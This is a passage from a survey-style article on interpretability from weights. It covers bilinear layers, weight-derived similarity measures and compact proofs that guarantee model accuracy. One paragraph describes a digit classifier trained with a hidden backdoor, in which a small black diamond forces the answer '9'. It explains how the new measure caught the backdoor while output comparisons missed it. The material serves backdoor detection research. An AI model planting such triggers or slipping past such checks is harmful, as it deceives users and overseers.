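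Their main language example comes from a six-layer model trained on children's stories. A sparse autoencoder feature in its fourth layer is active on words such as "not" and makes positive words more likely when the text would otherwise lead to a negative one. The feature's interaction matrix works like the one for x₁x₂, with one large positive eigenvalue (0.62) and one large negative one (−0.66). A feature for negative sentiment activates both eigenvectors about equally, so their effects cancel. If a negation feature is also present, the positive eigenvector dominates. When the feature was active, the activation computed from these two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with its real activation.

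Pearce and colleagues chose this circuit because it was clear. But across three models, two eigenvectors were enough for most features to reach a correlation above 0.75 with the feature's activations, again counting only inputs on which the feature was active. That result depended heavily on the autoencoder. Training one for 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, while its reconstruction error barely changed.

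The method derives a feature's activation from the weights, but the features are still chosen using activations, which can introduce the faults of relying on activations. In a one-layer image network that classifies digits, the digit classes supply the output directions, but the middle layers of deeper models have no such labels. Eigenvectors also have to be at right angles to each other, so they may mix several meanings when the network's own directions overlap.

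### The cost and the successors

Many current language models use SwiGLU, a bilinear layer with a smooth nonlinearity applied to one of the two sums. In a comparison on children's stories, the bilinear model reached a loss of 1.337 and the SwiGLU model 1.321 after the same amount of data. With equal training time, the SwiGLU model's advantage shrank to 0.001. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) still considers the gap a problem in some settings, and proposes a different nonlinearity to close it while keeping the weights readable.

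The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) notes that gated layers with a nonlinearity remain the default rather than bilinear ones, so anyone who wants a bilinear model has to train it from scratch. To use less compute, Pearce and colleagues instead gradually removed the nonlinearity from TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, while continuing its training on 400 million tokens. The loss ended about 0.05 higher than with ordinary continued training. An explanation of the converted model would apply to the original only to the extent that the conversion preserved its computations.

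Several successors extend the approach to more than one layer. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (2025) stacks three bilinear layers to classify photographs of digits, reaching about 85% accuracy. Discarding about 70% of the network's internal dimensions did not reduce this accuracy. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) replaces the linear features of an autoencoder with quadratic ones. The geometry of these features can be read from the autoencoder's weights, rather than from the weights of the model it describes.

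Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, also replaced the softmax in attention with the product of two linear attention patterns. The whole network is then a polynomial, and they can calculate how similar two such networks are without any data. Their measure is 1 only if one network's output is always a fixed positive multiple of the other's, so reordering neurons or rotating the residual stream doesn't change it.

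A test of the measure used a digit classifier with a hidden backdoor, trained to answer "9" whenever an image contained a small black diamond. Comparing the network's outputs on ordinary images before and after this training missed the change, while the new measure detected it and traced it to the output for 9. Ablation on a sample of text can't rule out rare behaviour of this kind. However, the test had a clean version of the network for comparison, which someone inspecting a finished model may not have. The measure also treats inputs as if they came from a bell curve in every direction, so it can count differences that never affect realistic images.

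### Scoring an explanation by the proof it permits

Ordinary networks don't reduce to polynomials, but one can still prove limits on what they do. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses such proofs to grade explanations of a network. A good explanation permits a short proof that guarantees a minimum level of performance close to the network's actual performance. The paper measures a proof's length mainly by the number of arithmetic operations needed to check it.

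Running a network on every input proves its exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of the network, but it takes a great many operations. At the other extreme, a proof that accuracy is at least 0% takes no work and is useless. Understanding the network should make it possible to prove a useful guarantee with much less work than trying every input.

They tested this on 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP layer, trained to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and copies what it attends to. If the list contains 40 and 39 and the other numbers are much smaller, 40 gets about 77% of the attention and the network answers 40. The table shows the guarantees from some of their 102 proof strategies, averaged over the networks:

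| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try all 16.8 million lists | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Consider three numbers at a time | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Consider two numbers at a time | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder worst cases | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| The same as the third row, with simplified attention and direct path | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations than the first. It relies on a property of softmax that guarantees the network is right on a list if it is right on certain simpler lists that combine to form it. Each simpler list contains the largest number, the last number and at most one other.

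Shorter proofs have to treat parts of the network separately and assume the worst about anything left unexplained. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation. An ordinary ablation sets the unexplained parts to zero or an average, while a pessimal ablation sets them to whatever values do the most harm. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts that depend on the same token. On one token the parts are 5 and −4, and on another they are −4 and 5. The sum is always 1, but a proof that takes the worst case of each part separately can only guarantee that it is at least −8. Adding the parts for each token first gives the correct minimum of 1. A refinement of this idea accounts for the difference between 34.9% and 70.2%.

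The results mostly support using proofs as a score. Proofs that used more of the explanation tended to be shorter. Among proofs of the same kind and length, guarantees were tighter for networks that matched the explanation more closely. But Gross and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs, which confirmed what they had already found, led to no substantial new insights. They also couldn't shorten the part of the proof about copying, although "the head copies what it attends to" seems a clear description.

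### Noise without structure

The biggest obstacle was small errors with no pattern. In these networks, the attention scores come from a product of four matrices, and a single rank-one matrix captures nearly all of it. Approximating each of the four matrices separately would shorten the proof, but each approximation leaves a small remainder, and Gross and colleagues could not explain how the remainders combine. Assuming the worst case made the possible error orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the guarantee was worthless.

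For example, if 10,000 errors of size 0.01 have random signs, they typically add up to about 1, but a proof that can't establish the signs has to allow for a total of 100. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks the errors just happen to cancel, with no short explanation. They suggest giving up certainty and estimating what happens in typical cases.

Depth makes the problem worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to generate proofs automatically from a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but uses one set of features to reconstruct several layers at once. This would remove the need to write a new proof by hand for each network. The error limit at each layer is

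error after layer ≤ K · (error before layer) + new error

where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. If K were 3 at each of eight layers, an initial error of 0.01 could grow to 66 even with no new errors. In practice the limit was useful within a single MLP layer of a small story-writing model, but for the whole model it guaranteed nothing.

Part of the new error comes from features that act on the same neuron at once. To avoid this, the researchers trained crosscoders in which one feature dominated each neuron on each token. Keeping only the dominant feature then preserved about 60% of the MLP layer's contribution to performance, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. This makes the features easier to reason about, but it is not enough to give a guarantee for the model.

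*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses neural network verification software to find circuits in image models that provably agree with the full network on every input in a chosen region. This rules out circuits that match the network only on the tested examples, but the guarantee covers only a region of similar images, which is a small fraction of the inputs a model might receive.

### Wrong or incomplete

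No whole language model of ordinary design has met the standard in any of this work, and noise is only one reason. A proof also needs a precise statement of what the network should do, such as "output the largest number". "Answer honestly" is too vague. A proof about average loss on a fixed collection of text would be precise enough, but it would not cover untested inputs, and covering them was the appeal of working from the weights. Even a good average leaves room for rare failures. A guarantee of 95.31% accuracy on lists of four numbers allows about 790,000 wrong answers, and a single one is enough for a backdoor. Partial results, such as a limit on what one layer can do, look more achievable.

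When a proof fails, the explanation may be wrong. Modular addition is one of many group operations. Another is combining two shuffles of five objects into one. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explained how networks learn such operations, and *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) recreated its experiments for shuffles of five and six objects and reached different conclusions. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) found that both had left much of the networks' structure unexplained. It offered a new explanation and tested it with compact proofs, which succeeded for a large fraction of the networks. Many of the networks for which the proofs failed turned out not to work as the explanation described.

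In Yip and colleagues' work, by contrast, the explanation was right to within a few per cent but the proof was loose. They could tell because the network has only 59 × 59 possible inputs, and they tried them all. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a test for explanations from any method, since they measure accuracy and simplicity together. The test is most informative when an explanation passes, because a short, tight proof is hard to get by luck. If the proof fails, researchers also need to measure how far the network departs from the explanation. In a large model, they can only do this on a sample of inputs. If the departures in the sample are small, either the proof is too loose or the explanation fails on rare inputs that the sample missed, and they can't tell which from the sample.
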